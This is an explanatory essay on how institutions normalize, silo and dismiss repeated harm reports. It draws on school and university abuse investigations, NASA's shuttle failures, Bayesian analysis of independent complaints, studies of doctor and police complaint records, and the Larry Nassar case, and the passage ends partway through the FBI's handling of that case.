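# Why institutions discount repeated harm reports, and what AI incident channels can learn

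## How a complaint moves through an institution and where it stops

A harm report is any statement to an institution that someone has been or may be harmed. It can come from a victim, a customer, an employee or monitoring software. Reports are repeated when two or more concern the same person, product or behavior. People who investigate abuse in schools, churches and sports bodies often find repeated reports spread over years before anyone acted, frequently from people who did not know of each other. AI companies now receive harm reports too, from users, staff and automated systems that flag accounts. They also have to decide which reports matter, and outsiders have had much longer to study how older institutions got those decisions wrong.

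An organization's incident channel is the whole process by which it receives, records, assesses and acts on harm reports. It may be a hotline supported by software and lawyers, or just a habit of telling the housemaster.

### Six steps

Suppose a rowing coach at a boarding school has started driving a sixteen-year-old rower back from the river alone, by a long route, with a hand on her knee. Before the school stops him, somebody has to notice that this is wrong and report it. Staff then have to write the report down, assess it, pass it to a person with enough authority, and get that person to act.

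People can see a warning sign without recognizing it. The other rowers think of the lifts as a perk, and the staff think the coach is generous with his time. Martin and Ricketson (2017), in *Why do institutions fail to protect children?*, summarize research for Australia's royal commission on child sexual abuse. They quote the staff handbook of an after-school program where one supervisor abused twelve children. In it, managers told employees they were doing a good job when children were "always hanging on you", so an employee who believed this would mistake a warning sign for good work.

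A student who knows she is being abused may still not report it because doing so would reveal that she broke a rule herself, such as by drinking with a coach at a school that expels students for alcohol. Former students gave this reason for their silence at Interlochen, an arts boarding school and summer camp in Michigan that hired a law firm to collect accounts of past abuse. In Sanghavi Law Office's *External Investigation of Historical Abuse* (2026), one student from the 1980s recalls being too worried about the penalty for alcohol to think of reporting a teacher. Others did not want a popular adult to lose his job.

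Suppose a student tells her housemistress that her coach touched her leg while driving her home from training. The housemistress might write "coach touched her leg in the car" or "upset about lifts from training", and only the first will alarm the next reader. At Geelong Grammar, an Australian boarding school, a mother said she had told the principal that a teacher made "sexual advances" toward her son. The principal testified that she had complained only of an attempt to massage the boy's thigh after a rugby injury. Martin and Ricketson offer the case as an example of people playing down what might affect them badly. It also shows how much depends on someone writing down a complaint the same day.

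Assessment begins with triage, the first sorting of reports by urgency and credibility. It ends with a comparison against an action threshold, the level of evidence or danger at which the institution's rules require it to act. The deputy head decides that a hand on a knee is poor judgment and speaks to the coach. Escalation, passing the report to someone with more authority inside or outside the institution, may then never happen, or it may be useless because the governors receive only the line "one staff conduct matter, resolved". Sometimes the person who sees the problem has no power to stop it. Former Interlochen students remembered a dormitory employee in the 1970s who disliked pupils' overnight stays at a teacher's house, and one of them doubted that the employee could have stopped the teacher.

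The last step can fail while everyone believes it has succeeded. The school lets the coach resign, and he finds a job forty miles away with a reference that mentions his results. Interlochen Public Radio's *A staffer left Interlochen amid abuse allegations* (2026) describes a similar real case. The public learned only recently why the man had left Interlochen. He went on to teach at three universities and resigned from the last in 2026, while it was investigating sexual harassment allegations against him.

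### Normalized, siloed, dismissed

A harm report is *normalized* when people treat it as ordinary or file it under a category that calls for no action, as when someone says, "He's like that with the whole crew." Reports are *siloed* when separate people or departments hold them and nobody sees them together, as when the housemistress knows about the lifts and the school nurse knows about another girl. A report is *dismissed* when someone rejects it without a proper inquiry because of who made it or the trouble that accepting it would cause, as when someone says, "She lost her seat in the boat, so of course she's complaining."

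In 2018, the University of Notre Dame normalized a complaint about Thomas King, a priest who ran Zahm Hall, a men's dormitory, from 1980 to 1997. Investigators whom the university later hired found that King had taken students to a gym locker room, supposedly out of concern for their health, and had them undress so that he could weigh them. He sexually touched or assaulted several people. The university did not pursue the 2018 complaint because, in the investigators' words, the weighing "was not properly understood as sexual" (*Sexual abuse by former Zahm and Sorin rectors confirmed after investigation*, The Observer, 2026). That complaint was not the first warning. Victims told the investigators that they had reported King to various officials over several years (McDonald, *Notre Dame Rector Sexually Abused Students Over 17 Years, Report Finds*, 2026).

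Officials can miss a pattern of complaints when reports are siloed, as happened with a second Notre Dame priest, David Porterfield. According to Christian (2026), in *2 former University of Notre Dame rectors sexually abused students, report finds*, Porterfield resigned in 1983 after a sexual abuse complaint, the university rehired him within a year, and another complaint followed in 1986. By 2009 Notre Dame knew of three separate allegations, yet that year its alumni association referred a former student with a substance abuse problem to him for counseling. The investigators blamed poor communication and recordkeeping inside the university. They also found that Notre Dame and the Congregation of Holy Cross, both priests' religious order, had coordinated too little for officials to see the pattern.

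Interlochen is the plainer example of dismissal. A former student who filed a report in the 1980s said staff accused the complainants of exaggerating and having "creative imaginations". Another said an administrator did not believe her mother.

In practice, these failures make one another more likely. An assessor who has never seen the earlier complaint will find it much easier to call the new one ordinary.

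### Why a second complaint may not help

A second complaint about the rowing coach should count for more than the first, and how much more can partly be calculated. Researchers have given several reasons why institutions may give it only the same weight, or even less.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied two accidents at the American space agency, NASA. The shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed, and Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam insulation struck its wing. Engineers had known about both problems for years. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how they came to accept them, which she calls the normalization of deviance. Some signals were mixed. A damaged flight would be followed by one with little or no damage, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the fault. Other signals were weak, because the circumstances seemed too odd to recur.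 Eventually the damage became so frequent that engineers took the repetition as proof that the shuttle was working as predicted. If the rowing school resembles NASA, the second complaint will cause less alarm than the first, because the staff already have a category for it and nothing visibly terrible happened last time.

Vaughan's other idea is structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure and its overseers' dependence on others for information obscure how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything. NASA's pre-launch review was formal, adversarial and open, but the senior people in it relied on project groups for their engineering data. Each judgment that the shuttle was safe to fly went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next one. A second complaint will therefore look like a first if a different person receives it, and will go up the hierarchy with the earlier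 judgment attached if the same person does.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker looks instead at the exchange between speaker and hearer. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for cases in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. Honest mistakes do not count, and in another paper, *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, she imagines a flight attendant who wrongs nobody when he ignores a bossy passenger's medical instructions until he realizes she is a nurse. Her real-life example of the injustice is Duwayne Brooks, who was with his friend Stephen Lawrence when a white gang murdered Lawrence, a Black teenager, in London in 1993. Police officers at the scene hardly questioned Brooks, their main witness, and mistook his distress for aggression. Fricker separates the failure to ask him from the failure to hear what he did say, and both matter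 for repeated reports. If the school thinks teenage girls are hysterical, it can discount each new girl's report as it did the first, and it will not ask whether other girls have something to report. Unlike Vaughan's account, Fricker's has the testable consequence that the same complaint should get further when it comes from someone the hearers respect.

Institutions also dismiss complaints for reasons other than prejudice against the speaker. A head teacher who fully believes a girl's complaint about her coach may still not want to lose the coach before a regatta.

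The psychologists Carly Smith and Jennifer Freyd use the term institutional betrayal for harm that an institution does to people who depend on it, including by failing to prevent abuse or to respond supportively when someone reports it. One former Interlochen student told the investigators that she could not say which trauma was greater, the adult's conduct or the way staff treated her after she reported it. After such treatment, a second complaint may never come, or it may come twenty years later, to a newspaper. Meanwhile the school hears nothing and concludes that the deputy head's quiet word worked. This silence is the reassuring part of another of Vaughan's mixed signals, but here the institution itself caused it.

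### Cover-up and neglect

Neglect can do the same damage as a cover-up, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what a report means and hide it from people who would act on it. Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she went to the National Archives to read the documents behind the official report on Challenger. That report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers", but the documents changed her mind, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Everyone at the agency knew about the seals and the foam, but they had defined the risk as acceptable, step by step, while following their own rules.

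The distinction between cover-up and neglect matters most when an institution tries to fix itself, because removing a guilty official may end a cover-up but is unlikely to end neglect. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early. But the new central safety office never received the direct authority that the presidential commission had recommended, and local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Columbia was lost seventeen years after Challenger, and Vaughan attributes both losses to much the same organizational causes.

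Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution lost a complaint or hid it. Interlochen no longer had a personnel file for the first teacher under investigation and had purged some other old files. Its current policy requires it to keep them for only seven years, so records can disappear without anyone intending to hide them. Herguth (2026) reports in *Priestly secrets and sexual misconduct at University of Notre Dame* that critics think others enabled the abuse there and possibly covered it up, while the investigators emphasized communication and recordkeeping. Bad filing is a plausible explanation for the 2009 counseling referral, but a less convincing one for the rehiring of a priest less than a year after he resigned over a complaint.

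### Who investigates, and with what powers

Most of what outsiders know about such cases comes from independent investigations, which are run by people outside the institution's chain of command. These investigators' powers vary greatly.

A government sets up a statutory inquiry under a law that gives the inquiry its powers. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, a minister writes the terms of reference after consulting the chair, and the chair can order witnesses to testify and organizations to hand over documents. An inspector general is a watchdog attached to an American government agency but protected by law from the agency's managers. Inspectors general largely choose their own investigations, have a right to the agency's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, though most cannot force former employees to testify. A law firm hired by an institution has none of these powers. The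 client decides what the firm investigates, and anyone outside the client's control can refuse to cooperate.

Interlochen's investigation shows how much a client can shape an inquiry. According to Michigan Public's *Abuses at Interlochen Center for the Arts over the past 70 years* (2026), it began after a former student complained about a music teacher's conduct in the 1970s. The school first limited the law firm it hired to investigating that teacher, then widened the scope to all adults in June 2025. It asked the firm to prioritize physical misconduct and finish by summer 2026. The lawyers conducted about 180 interviews and gathered some 70 firsthand accounts concerning 47 adults. They did not determine whether the conduct had occurred or whether the school had responded properly. Only ten current or former employees spoke to them about the school's response, and none had been an administrator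 there in the 1960s or 1970s. As a result, the lawyers' report contains much more about what students say they experienced than about what the school knew.

Notre Dame's investigators went further and made findings. Helen Cantwell, a Debevoise & Plimpton lawyer and former sex crimes prosecutor, confirmed through 101 interviews and more than 1,000 documents that King had subjected 15 students to the weighing. She asked to interview King, but his lawyer refused. Her work did not settle everything about the priest, and Holy Cross College, the neighboring school where he taught until 2007, hired a different law firm for its own review.

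Critics attacked her findings quickly. In *ND's sex abuse report fails the survivors and the University* (2026), a letter to the student newspaper The Observer, a former Zahm resident points to a passage about 1997, when a student and his father told the university about the weighing. No records of those meetings exist, and the vice president then responsible for student affairs had only a vague memory of discussing the subject. The letter writer argues that the university was on notice from then on, and that the investigators excused it. Herguth adds that the investigators did not name the officials whom victims said they had told, and that some accusers say nobody interviewed them. These are serious complaints about accountability, but they do less to undermine the account of how reports got lost, since the 1997 episode makes the failure it describes look worse. Notre Dame has since promised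 to track reports centrally, share them with the order and report to its trustees every year, according to Notre Dame News' *University of Notre Dame releases external investigation report* (2026).

Even a fully empowered inquiry works from a skewed sample. It begins because a failure has come to light, often after one complainant refused to give up. Complaints that were handled well or turned out to be mistaken seldom get a public investigation. Interlochen Center for the Arts' *External Investigation* records a few of both. In 2005 the school reported an arts teacher to the police and fired him, and he was convicted. A graduate from the 1990s said she had felt "heard, believed, and valued". The lawyers also contacted some people whom others believed to be victims but who denied having been abused. Such material can't show how often a hand on a knee leads to something worse, or how often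 the six steps work. Research does not supply these rates either. Martin and Ricketson cite a literature search that found 4,400 articles on child sexual abuse, of which 41 examined the cultures of institutions.

Hindsight is the other difficulty. Something on the shuttle deviated from expectations on every mission, and Vaughan stresses that seal erosion and falling foam stood out as signals of danger only after the accidents. An investigator who knows the outcome will find the warnings easily and may forget the many other concerns that decision-makers had at the time. It is fairer to judge a decision by what the person making it knew then and what a few questions would have revealed. Some past decisions look more forgivable by that standard, but Notre Dame's in 2018 does not. The complaint was already about a priest weighing undressed students, which was enough to warrant an inquiry.

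## What a second and third complaint are worth as evidence

How much the deputy head should worry about the rowing coach depends on how common harmful coaches are and how much more likely students are to complain about a harmful coach than a harmless one. Suppose one coach in a hundred harms students, and students are ten times as likely to complain about a coach who does. These numbers are only illustrations, but they are enough to work out how complaints should add up.

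The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 1% chance becomes odds of 1 to 99. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of how probability theory applies to trials, gives this version of the rule:

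*posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds*

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the ratio is ten. One complaint moves the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a 9% chance that the coach is harming students. A second complaint, if independent of the first, multiplies the odds by ten again, to 100:99, or a 50% chance. A third moves them to 1,000:99, or 91%.

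People who hear "ten times as likely" tend to expect the chance that a coach is harmful to be much higher than 9% after one complaint. They forget how rare harmful coaches are, a mistake psychologists call the base rate fallacy. In a school system with 10,000 coaches, 100 of them harmful and each with one student, if students complain about 30% of harmful coaches and 3% of harmless ones, there will be 30 complaints about harmful coaches and 297 about harmless ones. If each coach has a second student who complains at the same rates, then of the coaches who drew the first complaint, 9 harmful ones and about 9 harmless ones will draw another.

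It is therefore reasonable for a deputy head to stay calm after one complaint. But if each complaint goes to a different person who doesn't know about the others, each recipient starts from 1% and arrives at 9%. If the school's threshold for action is 50%, nobody will ever reach it, even though five independent complaints together would justify a belief of more than 99.9%. Each recipient has calculated correctly from the information she had. A single deputy head can also make the mistake of starting again from 1% each time, if he treats every complaint as closed once he has spoken to the coach.

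The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows for a real school. If only one coach in a thousand is harmful, it takes four complaints for the probability of harm to reach about 91%. If instead a complaint is only three times as likely when the harm is real, it takes five to pass 50%. But as long as complaints are more likely when the harm is real, each independent one raises the probability, and an institution that assesses every complaint as if it were the first ignores that increase.

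### When the second report repeats the first

Multiplying by ten a second time is right only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that one complaint doesn't make another more likely once we know whether the coach is harmful. Students who talk to each other can easily break this condition. If the second student heard the first one's story at dinner, she might complain even though the story is false. Her report may then be only twice as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, which brings the odds to 20 to 99, or 17%. If she signs a copy of the first student's letter, and would have signed it whether or not the harm was real, the ratio is one and the probability stays at 9%.

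| Number of reports | Independent reports | Each report assessed afresh | Later reports share a source with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | 29% |

The English murder trial of Sally Clark shows how badly wrong the assumption of independence can go. Her two baby sons died in similar circumstances, in 1996 and 1998. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a pediatrician testified that a family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of losing a child to sudden infant death syndrome, and he multiplied that figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. This calculation treats the deaths as independent, but genes or surroundings may predispose a family to them, which would make the second much less surprising than the first. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

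Complaints can share an innocent cause even when the people making them have never met. A coach with a harsh manner who decides who rows in the first boat may draw complaints from students in five different years. So even if the students never talked to each other, their complaints may not be independent evidence.

Collusion and copying leave traces that an investigator can look for. A text message or diary entry written before the reporters had any contact is good evidence that a report is independent. If two students describe a detour past a disused boatyard, and nobody had mentioned it to either of them, the detail makes both accounts more convincing. But if they give the same wrong date, one probably took it from the other. Investigators can also interview people separately and ask each when she first heard of the other complaint. The best check may be to look for people who could hardly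 have influenced one another, such as students at the coach's previous school.

Publicity is harder to assess because it encourages both true and false reports. Suppose a newspaper names the coach, and this raises the chance of a true report from 30% to 60% and of a false one from 3% to 15%. The likelihood ratio falls from ten to four. A report made after the article is therefore weaker evidence than an earlier one, but two such reports, if otherwise independent, multiply the odds by sixteen, compared with ten for a single early report. An institution that dismisses everyone who came forward after the news broke is discarding a good deal of evidence.

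### What happened to doctors with several complaints

Researchers can use complaint records to check whether repeated complaints predict anything. In *Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints*, Bismark, Spittal and colleagues (2013) collected 18,907 formal complaints about doctors. Patients had made these complaints to health ombudsmen in seven of Australia's eight states and territories between 2000 and 2011. Three percent of practicing doctors accounted for 49 percent of the complaints, and one percent accounted for a quarter.

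The researchers followed each doctor from the first complaint onward. A doctor with two complaints was about twice as likely to draw another as a doctor with one, and a doctor with five was about six times as likely. The chance of drawing another complaint within two years was 57% after a third complaint and 79% after a fifth.

The study predicted complaints rather than harm. The ombudsmen generally did not rule on who was right, and the study measured complaints per doctor rather than per patient. A doctor might therefore draw repeated complaints because he was dangerous, rude or busy. Rudeness can't explain all of the pattern, because Bismark and colleagues got very similar results when they kept only the 10,010 complaints about more serious matters, such as poor clinical care and sexual contact.

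The group then developed a risk score called PRONE (Predicted Risk of New Event), which a regulator can recalculate each time a complaint arrives. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2019) extended the score to 14 professions and 715,415 people. It also adjusted for the average clinical hours of people of the same profession, sex and age, which dealt with part of the workload problem. After that adjustment, a person with one earlier complaint was still 2.6 times as likely to receive a new complaint as a person with none, and a person with seven or more was twelve times as likely. A complaint about sexual boundaries in the past year raised the risk more than one about treatment.

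The score worked much better for doctors than for nurses. Of the doctors it flagged as high-risk, 93% drew another complaint within two years. For nurses the figure was 6%, and the tool would have flagged more than 95,000 of them. Spittal and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely people complain about nurses, which leaves few patterns to find. Schools probably resemble nursing more than medicine in this respect. Even among doctors, the high-risk flag caught only 18% of those who went on to draw a complaint, because the researchers chose a strict cutoff to avoid false alarms. They suggest using the score mainly to decide which files deserve a closer look.

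Researchers have since found similar patterns outside Australia. Morris and Spittal (2023), in *Grading pharmacists' risk of complaints to a regulator*, built a version of the score for 17,308 pharmacists in Ontario, and a prior complaint was again one of the predictors. *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) covered all 881,876 physicians licensed in the United States. It counted only malpractice claims that had ended in a payment, which are a better measure of harm because most involve probable negligence, according to earlier research. Among physicians with no paid claim between 2009 and 2013, 3.3% had at least one in the next five years, compared with 12% of those with one earlier paid claim, 22% of those with two, and 37% of those with three or more.

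Hyman and colleagues also tested whether bad luck could explain this by simulating claims that landed on physicians at random, at each state's usual rate. Of the 1,214 physicians who started with three or more claims, 92 later had three or more again, while the simulation produced almost none. High-risk specialties didn't explain the pattern either. In separate data from Illinois, one earlier claim roughly tripled the risk of another in the riskier specialties and roughly quadrupled it in the others.

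The researchers then tested whether publicity about past claims helps cause new ones. Lawyers might pursue a physician because they know he has paid before. Nineteen states publish physicians' paid claims, and the rest generally do not. If publicity mattered much, past claims should predict future ones more strongly in those nineteen states. The researchers found no significant difference.

### Complaints against the police

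Repeated complaints are harder to interpret in police work, because an officer who makes many arrests in a violent district will anger more people than one in a quiet district, even if both behave well. Across Chicago's police districts, the rate ranged from 0.17 to 0.62 civilian complaints per officer each year.

In *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (2018), Rozema and Schanzenbach tried to remove this difference by comparing each officer with others in the same district during the same six months, and allowing for age and experience. They also gave less weight to scores based on little evidence. They scored officers on complaints from 2002 to 2008, then checked which officers were involved in civil rights lawsuits from 2009 to 2014. The worst-scoring 1%, about 120 officers, led to almost five times the usual number of payouts and over four times the usual damages. Lawyers could not have used complaint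 histories to pick out these officers, because the records were not public until late 2015.

The neighborhoods didn't explain it either. When officers changed districts, their earlier records almost exactly predicted how many complaints they would draw relative to their new colleagues. This is close to the check on the coach's previous school, since people in the new district were unlikely to know those who had complained in the old one. Hard work would not explain why the worst 1% also drew about four times as many complaints about off-duty behavior, which includes drunk driving and domestic violence.

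For the bottom 80% of officers, however, complaint scores had no relation to later lawsuits, so a moderate number of complaints meant very little. This supports discounting and doesn't fit the coach example, where every independent complaint counts. The likely reason is that police officers annoy people in the normal course of their job, so an ordinary complaint has a likelihood ratio close to one. A paid malpractice claim is rarer and harder to get, so even one is informative.

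Officials in Chicago upheld only 2.4% of civilian complaints. They dropped more than half because the person complaining did not swear a formal statement, which carried a warning about perjury. Rozema and Schanzenbach found that the unsworn complaints predicted lawsuits as well as the sworn ones did, so the requirement removed many complaints without making the remaining ones more predictive.

Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, also studied Chicago, using data from 2010 to 2018 and a different outcome, whether officials upheld a complaint against the officer in the following two years. They compared two simple ways of selecting 7% of the force. The first took every officer with an upheld complaint in the past five years, and the second took the same number of officers with the most complaints of any kind. In the first group, 3% had a new complaint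 upheld, against 5% in the second. The researchers' advice is to "focus on patterns, not events", and they found the same result in public data from New York.

Activity and assignment explained 41% of the variation in officers' predicted on-duty risk, so the concern that busy officers look riskier has a real basis. But when Stoddard and colleagues adjusted for both, 70% of the officers originally flagged stayed on the list. Where the adjusted and unadjusted lists differed, the unadjusted list predicted misconduct better.

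None of this means that a police force can solve its problems by finding a few bad officers. The riskiest 5% of officers accounted for only 22% of those with upheld on-duty misconduct. Rozema and Schanzenbach estimate that replacing the worst 1% with average officers would have saved Chicago over $6 million in payouts from 2009 to 2014. That is about 2% of what the city was paying in misconduct cases, which was nearly $50 million a year.

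### Fairness to the accused

People who want to discount unproven complaints have good reasons. Some accusations are false, and a count of complaints is easy to manipulate once everyone knows it matters. Schofield (2024), writing in the South Seattle Emerald about the Chicago research, points out that someone with a grudge could file enough complaints to get an officer flagged. Many police departments destroy or restrict complaints they did not uphold, often on the grounds that an officer's career shouldn't suffer for something that may never have happened.

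The 3% in the coach example already accounts for false accusations. About ten of every eleven coaches with one complaint in that example are innocent. Complaints in a grudge campaign aren't independent, so an investigator who finds that five complaints came from one person should treat them much more like one complaint. Some jobs also draw more complaints than others, and the comparison should account for that. If the teacher in charge of discipline has a 15% chance of drawing a complaint when he has done nothing wrong and a 30% chance when he has, the ratio is two, and the school should give a complaint against him less weight than one against the art teacher.

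Even after these corrections, some innocent coaches will have two independent complaints, and in the example they are as common as guilty coaches with two. The school's obligations to such a coach depend on what it proposes to do. Opening an inquiry and finding someone guilty are separate decisions with different consequences, so each needs its own threshold. Legal scholars have applied decision theory to standards of proof since the 1960s, and the same reasoning works here. Suppose that ignoring a harmful coach is twenty times as bad as putting a harmless one through a short, confidential inquiry. If the inquiry would uncover real harm, it is worth opening whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 21, or just under 5%, the point at which the expected harm from either choice is equal. One complaint puts the chance at 9%, which is enough to justify an inquiry.

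Firing the coach is a much more serious step. If the school thinks that wrongly ending a career is as bad as wrongly keeping a harmful coach, it should fire him only if the probability that he is harmful is above 50%. If it thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. These weights are moral judgments, and reasonable people will choose different ones. Calling the police needs its own threshold. OpenAI faced this problem when it had to decide which flagged accounts to refer to the police.

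Keeping these thresholds separate answers most of the fairness objection. Even in the riskiest 1% of Chicago officers, only about 12% had an on-duty complaint upheld in the next two years. Officials upheld so few complaints that this figure surely understates misconduct, but they still could not have defended a rule that fired everyone in the group. They could have defended reading those officers' files and talking to them.

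Convicting people based on the number of accusations can also make the accusations less informative. Courts usually judge each charge separately. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) imagine a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty of each of two offenses in a court that requires 90%. The court acquits him of both, even though the chance that he committed at least one is 96%. If courts convicted on the combined figure instead, offenders and witnesses would respond to the change. In Pei and Strulovici's model, an offender may then behave so that when one witness has something true to report, another is less likely to, which makes the reports much less informative. An abuser who knows that it takes two accusers to convict him has a reason to stop at one victim. A school can avoid creating that incentive by using the number of complaints to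 decide how thoroughly to investigate, and requiring evidence of particular acts before it punishes anyone.

The findings of a fair inquiry should also affect how much a complaint counts. Chicago's categories separate cases where investigators exonerated the officer from cases where the evidence was insufficient. A complaint shown to be false should stop counting against the coach, while one that nobody could prove should keep some weight. The coach should get to hear the complaints and answer them, because his answers are evidence too.

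Police unions and others warn that scrutiny makes officers stop doing their jobs. *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) found that Chicago officers behaved better after officials upheld a complaint against them and showed no sign of disengaging from their work. This is some evidence that inquiries can do good without ending careers.

A school that asks no questions until it has two complaints will also leave many harmful coaches in place. Of the 100 in the example, 42 draw a complaint from just one student, and only 9 draw complaints from both. If the school opens an inquiry after the first complaint, it can speak to the other student.

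## Larry Nassar: reports passed between sports bodies and the FBI

Larry Nassar was a doctor at Michigan State University from 1996 to 2016. For most of that time, he was also the national medical coordinator of USA Gymnastics, the sport's governing body in the United States. He sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women, almost always while pretending to treat them. Athletes and parents complained about him for nearly twenty years. The FBI learned of the allegations in July 2015, but he kept seeing patients for more than a year.

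Most of what outsiders know about the institutions' part comes from two investigations. One was by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which the US Olympic Committee's board hired in 2018 to find out who had known what, and when. *The Constellation of Factors Underlying Larry Nassar's Abuse of Athletes* (McPhee and Dowden, 2018) draws on more than 100 interviews and access to 1.3 million documents. The committee agreed not to direct the investigators and to let them publish everything, but they could not compel anyone to help, and the FBI gave them no documents. Nassar's victims declined to speak to them, partly because they doubted the firm's independence, so the account of the early complaints relies on court statements, lawsuits and press reports.

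The Justice Department's inspector general investigated the FBI, published his findings in July 2021, and summarized them for a Senate committee that September (Horowitz, 2021, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). His office interviewed more than 60 witnesses, but it could not compel nine of them, including the supervisor who had handled the case, to answer questions until the department decided in 2020 not to prosecute.

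Together the two investigations establish this sequence:

| Date | Who reported | To whom | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | A 16-year-old gymnast | Michigan State's gymnastics coach | Told Nassar, according to the gymnast |
| 1999–2001 | Three Michigan State athletes | Athletic trainers and a track coach | Took no apparent action |
| 2004 | A 17-year-old patient | Meridian Township police | Accepted Nassar's explanation |
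| 2014 | A recent graduate | Michigan State and its police | University found no misconduct |
| June 17, 2015 | A gymnast's coach | USA Gymnastics | Hired a private investigator |
| July 25, 2015 | USA Gymnastics | US Olympic Committee | Nothing |
| July 28, 2015 | USA Gymnastics | FBI, Indianapolis | Interviewed one gymnast by phone |
| May 2016 | USA Gymnastics | FBI, Los Angeles | Investigated, but did not tell local police |
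| August 4, 2016 | A former gymnast | The Indianapolis Star | Named Nassar on September 12 |
| August 29, 2016 | The same gymnast | Michigan State police | Searched his home on September 20 |

### Complaints in Michigan

McPhee and Dowden list about ten reports between 1997 and 2004, made to almost as many different coaches, trainers, parents and police. Most of those people treated what they heard as normal. Some of Nassar's hands-on treatments were legitimate, so a coach could easily take a complaint for a misunderstanding. When a runner said that Nassar had penetrated her, her coach replied that he was "an Olympic doctor and he should know what he is doing". A volleyball player told a trainer that Nassar's treatment had made her uncomfortable. She came away believing that filing a complaint would mean accusing him of a crime, and she did not file one. A softball player had reportedly already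 told the same trainer about him.

The first gymnast in the table confided in Kathie Klages, the university's head gymnastics coach. Klages asked the other girls whether they had felt uncomfortable with Nassar, and one said yes. The first gymnast testified that Klages reported neither complaint and instead told Nassar, who abused the gymnast again at her next appointment. Klages later said she could not recall any report before 2016.

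In 2004, the police sent the 17-year-old to a hospital for a forensic examination, then interviewed Nassar, who gave them a PowerPoint presentation about his technique. They did not ask another doctor about the technique, and they closed the case without sending it to a prosecutor.

Michigan State's inquiry ten years later, under the federal law against sex discrimination in education (Title IX), was more thorough. The graduate said that Nassar had massaged her breasts and genital area and had carried on after she told him he was hurting her. The specialists the investigators consulted were all Nassar's colleagues, and they vouched for him. One of them, an athletic trainer, said she had never had a complaint about him, although she had reportedly received one in the early 2000s. The investigators decided they could not call the treatment medically inappropriate, and therefore could not call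 it sexual.

The university wrote two versions of its conclusions. In the graduate's copy, it thanked her for a claim that helped it examine its practices. In the internal copy, it described how Nassar had exposed the clinic to legal liability. The university told Nassar to have another person in the room during sensitive procedures but never checked that he did. William Strampel, the dean who gave him that instruction, wrote in September 2016 that he had not heard about the 2004 police case.

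Almost a year after the inquiry, the campus police sent the graduate's complaint to the county prosecutor and recommended a misdemeanor charge. The prosecutor's office declined to file the charge in December 2015, reasoning that the procedure seemed "a very innovative and helpful manipulation". By then the FBI had known for more than four months that three gymnasts had made similar allegations, but it had not told any state or local authorities.

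### Five weeks at USA Gymnastics

Those allegations began with Sarah Jantzi, a coach who overheard one of her gymnasts telling another that Nassar's treatment made her uncomfortable. Jantzi phoned USA Gymnastics on June 17, 2015, and named two other gymnasts who might feel the same way. She asked Steve Penny, its chief executive, whether she should report it to other authorities, and he said he would handle it. Penny later told McPhee and Dowden that nobody had described abuse to him at that stage.

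Penny and three board members decided that they could not yet tell whether this was abuse or an uncomfortable medical procedure. USA Gymnastics hired Fran Sepler, a workplace investigator, who interviewed three gymnasts in July. The third described penetration and suspected that Nassar was getting sexual gratification from it. Sepler called this an unambiguous claim of sexual abuse and recommended going to the police. Jantzi had named two gymnasts on June 17 and reported another about two weeks later. McPhee and Dowden found no evidence that Sepler ever contacted one of the first two, or that anyone tried to schedule an interview with the gymnast reported later.

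On July 11 Penny had emailed himself a list of thoughts that included "Contact the FBI". USA Gymnastics did so sixteen days later. It had waited for enough evidence to justify ending a doctor's career before taking the much smaller step of reporting a suspicion to law enforcement.

### Fourteen months at the FBI

Penny met three agents in Indianapolis on July 28. He described what the three gymnasts had said, told the agents that all three gymnasts were available for interviews, and gave them Nassar's videos and slides. The agents did not formally open an investigation or write an official record of the meeting. Five weeks later they interviewed one gymnast by telephone, but they never interviewed the other two.

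Arranging interviews was somewhat difficult. Emails that McPhee and Dowden obtained show that one gymnast had not returned three calls and another had postponed her interview until after a competition. But the second gymnast's mother wrote on August 27 that her daughter wanted to cooperate fully, and Penny told the FBI that she was available.

In early September the agents and a federal prosecutor concluded that Indianapolis was the wrong place for the case because none of the alleged crimes had happened there. They also doubted that Nassar had broken federal law. That doubt was a good reason to call the police in Michigan, but they did not. The prosecutor told the agents to send the case to the FBI's Lansing office, which was close to the university and was a branch of the Detroit office. On September 4 the Indianapolis office told USA Gymnastics that it had transferred the case to Detroit.

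Horowitz found no evidence that the case reached Lansing. The Indianapolis supervisor said he had filled out a transfer form, but neither he nor anyone else could find it in the FBI's computers. McPhee and Dowden, who had no FBI records, believed the case had been transferred, and wrote in 2018 that the Detroit office had taken no visible action for nearly eight months.

After those eight months, USA Gymnastics went to the FBI's Los Angeles office. Agents took the allegations seriously, opened an investigation and interviewed several women. They heard about assaults at the national training center in Texas but did not tell the local sheriff until after the police in Michigan had acted. They also did not contact Lansing.

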